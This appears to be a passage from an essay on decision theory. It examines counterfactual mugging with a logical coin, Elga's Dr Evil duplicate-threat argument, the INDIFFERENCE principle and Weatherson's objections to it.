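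A better reply is that every imaginable Predictor that rewards refusal has an opposite that rewards paying under the same conditions. If the two are equally likely, they cancel out, and only Omega's offer affects the decision. Equal likelihood is plausible for Predictors that nobody has evidence about. But such Predictors may together be far more probable than Omega, so even a slight difference in likelihood between the two kinds would outweigh Omega's offer.

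### A coin that could not have landed otherwise

Another version replaces the coin with a mathematical fact. The Predictor looks up the 10,000th digit of pi, which the agent doesn't know. If the digit is even, the Predictor asks the agent for $100. If the digit is odd, it pays the agent $10,000, but only if it predicted that the agent would pay when told the digit was even. If the agent considers even and odd equally likely before doing any calculation, it again values a policy of paying at $4,950.

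Suppose the 10,000th digit of pi is even. It could not have been odd, whereas an ordinary coin could have landed the other way. An agent that pays gives up $100 for a reward that it would not receive in any possible world.

The simulation argument also becomes harder to apply. If the digit were odd, the Predictor couldn't simulate the agent in a situation in which it was even. It could only tell the simulated agent that the digit was even and prevent it from finding out otherwise. An agent in a closed room can't check how a coin landed, but with a computer it can calculate a digit of pi. If its answer is even, either it is real or something is interfering with its arithmetic. CDT therefore recommends that an agent pay if it can't do the calculation and gives even odds to being simulated, but refuse if it has done the calculation and trusts the answer.

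The agent can avoid this by choosing a policy before it calculates, as it can when it is able to work out the Predictor's forecast, but it has to decide how much calculation to set aside. Few people would pay if the Predictor used the first digit of pi and offered a reward if that digit was not 3. The 10,000th digit seems different only because most people haven't worked it out.

The policy view looks more reasonable when the game has many rounds, each with a new digit. About half of the digits will be odd, so an agent that pays will average close to $4,950 a round, although no single digit could have been different. An agent that plays once and already knows the digit can't appeal to this average without explaining why its round should count as part of a series.

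### Dr Evil and his duplicate

A simulated agent has a reason to pay the $100 only if it cares about the real agent's money. Threats against copies can work on agents that care only about themselves. *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief* (Elga, 2004) describes such a threat. Dr Evil is in an impregnable base on the moon and plans to destroy the Earth. The Philosophy Defense Force tells him in a message that it has just created a duplicate of him in a replica of the base, and that the duplicate has exactly the same experiences, including reading the message. If the duplicate does not surrender within ten minutes, the Force will torture it. Dr Evil knows that the Force's messages are always true.

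Dr Evil doesn't care what happens to duplicates, but the threat still matters to him unless he is sure that he isn't one. Let *d* be his credence that he is the duplicate, T the badness of torture and V the value he places on his plan. Surrendering is better when *d*T > (1 − *d*)V. Elga argues that *d* should be one half, so Dr Evil should surrender if torture would be worse for him than losing his plan. CDT and EDT agree about this, because each man's choice is evidence about his own fate only through its effects.

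The threat depends on the duplicate's existence. Elga's INDIFFERENCE principle requires equal credence in any two subjectively indistinguishable positions within the same possible world. It does not require an ordinary person to give equal credence to being a brain in a vat, because such a brain may exist only in a different and very improbable world. If the Force only analysed Dr Evil's psychology to predict whether he would surrender, there would be no duplicate, and he could safely ignore the threat. He could also ignore it if some detail of his surroundings proved that he was on the moon.

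If Dr Evil chose a policy before the message arrived, he would choose never to surrender, because he would still know who he is and that policy is best for him alone. Once the message arrives, the belief that he might be the duplicate moves him away from this ex ante policy and towards surrender, since he and the duplicate each want to protect only themselves. In the mugging, the real and simulated agents want the same thing, so the belief that it might be a simulation moves an agent that follows CDT towards the ex ante policy.

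Elga defends his principle with a simpler case. Researchers duplicate a man named Al while he sleeps, and the two wake in indistinguishable states. The researchers also toss a coin that has a 10 per cent chance of landing heads and no effect on the duplication. Let *a* be the credence that someone who wakes should have in being Al. His credence in heads should be 0.1, and learning that he was Al would not change it. His credence that the coin landed heads and he is Al is therefore 0.1*a*, and his credence that it landed tails and he is the duplicate is 0.9(1 − *a*). Elga's controversial claim is that learning that one of these two combinations is true should also leave his credence in heads at 0.1. This means that

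0.1*a* / (0.1*a* + 0.9(1 − *a*)) = 0.1,

so *a* is one half.

To support this claim, Elga imagines that only Al wakes if the coin lands heads and only the duplicate wakes if it lands tails, while the other stays in a coma. Whoever wakes knows that either the coin landed heads and he is Al, or it landed tails and he is the duplicate. Elga argues that he has learned nothing about the coin, because someone was going to wake in exactly this state however it landed. His memories of being Al and his relief at having escaped the coma don't show that he is Al, because the duplicate would have the same memories and feel the same relief.

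Weatherson (2005), in *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?*, rejects this step. The man who wakes knows that the coin landed heads if and only if he is Al. If he has no basis for a definite credence that he is Al, he no longer has one for heads either. Weatherson compares him to Jane, who knows that Mack rolled a fair die to decide which of six horses to back, but knows nothing about the horses. When she hears that Mack won his bet, she learns that the die landed on two if and only if the second horse won. Her belief about the die then becomes as uncertain as her belief about the horse.

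The equation supports this objection. If the man thought he was 90 per cent likely to be Al, the left-hand side would be 0.09/0.18, and his credence in heads would rise to one half. It stays at 0.1 only if he already considers himself equally likely to be either man, which is what Elga set out to prove. Elga can say that his claim about the coma is plausible in its own right, but the claim is unlikely to persuade anyone who doubts his conclusion.

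Weatherson also objects more broadly that INDIFFERENCE treats ignorance as if it were a known chance. A roulette player has good reason to give each of 37 slots the same probability, but someone who can't tell which of two people he is has no comparable reason to settle on one half. Weatherson would represent that person's beliefs by a range, such as 0.2 to 0.8 for each possibility, which treats the two alike without choosing a number. He adds that INDIFFERENCE fails if there are infinitely many duplicates. The person is certain to be one of them, so his credences should add up to 1, but equal positive credences would add up to more than 1 and credences of zero would add up to 0.

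Dr Evil may still have to surrender if one half is replaced with a range. If torture is ten times as bad for him as losing the plan, he should surrender when *d* is above 1/11, or about 9 per cent. Every value from 0.2 to 0.8 is above that, so he should still surrender. To avoid this conclusion, he would need a range that extended below 9 per cent, and even then his beliefs would not clearly favour holding out. In the mugging, an agent with a range of credences should pay as long as its lowest credence that it is the simulation is above 1/101.

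Elga is uneasy about one consequence of his view. Dr Evil could prepare for the threat by filling his base with brains in vats, each in the same subjective state as him and each facing torture if it surrenders. If the Force threatens *n* duplicates and Dr Evil has *m* brains, he should surrender only when *n*T > V + *m*T. A few hundred brains would protect him against a single duplicate. The Force could respond with thousands of duplicates and Dr Evil with millions of brains, in what Elga calls a "brain race". Extra copies give an agent no reason to pay the mugger unless they affect the forecast, but every brain in this race adds T to one side of the inequality, because each would suffer its own torture.
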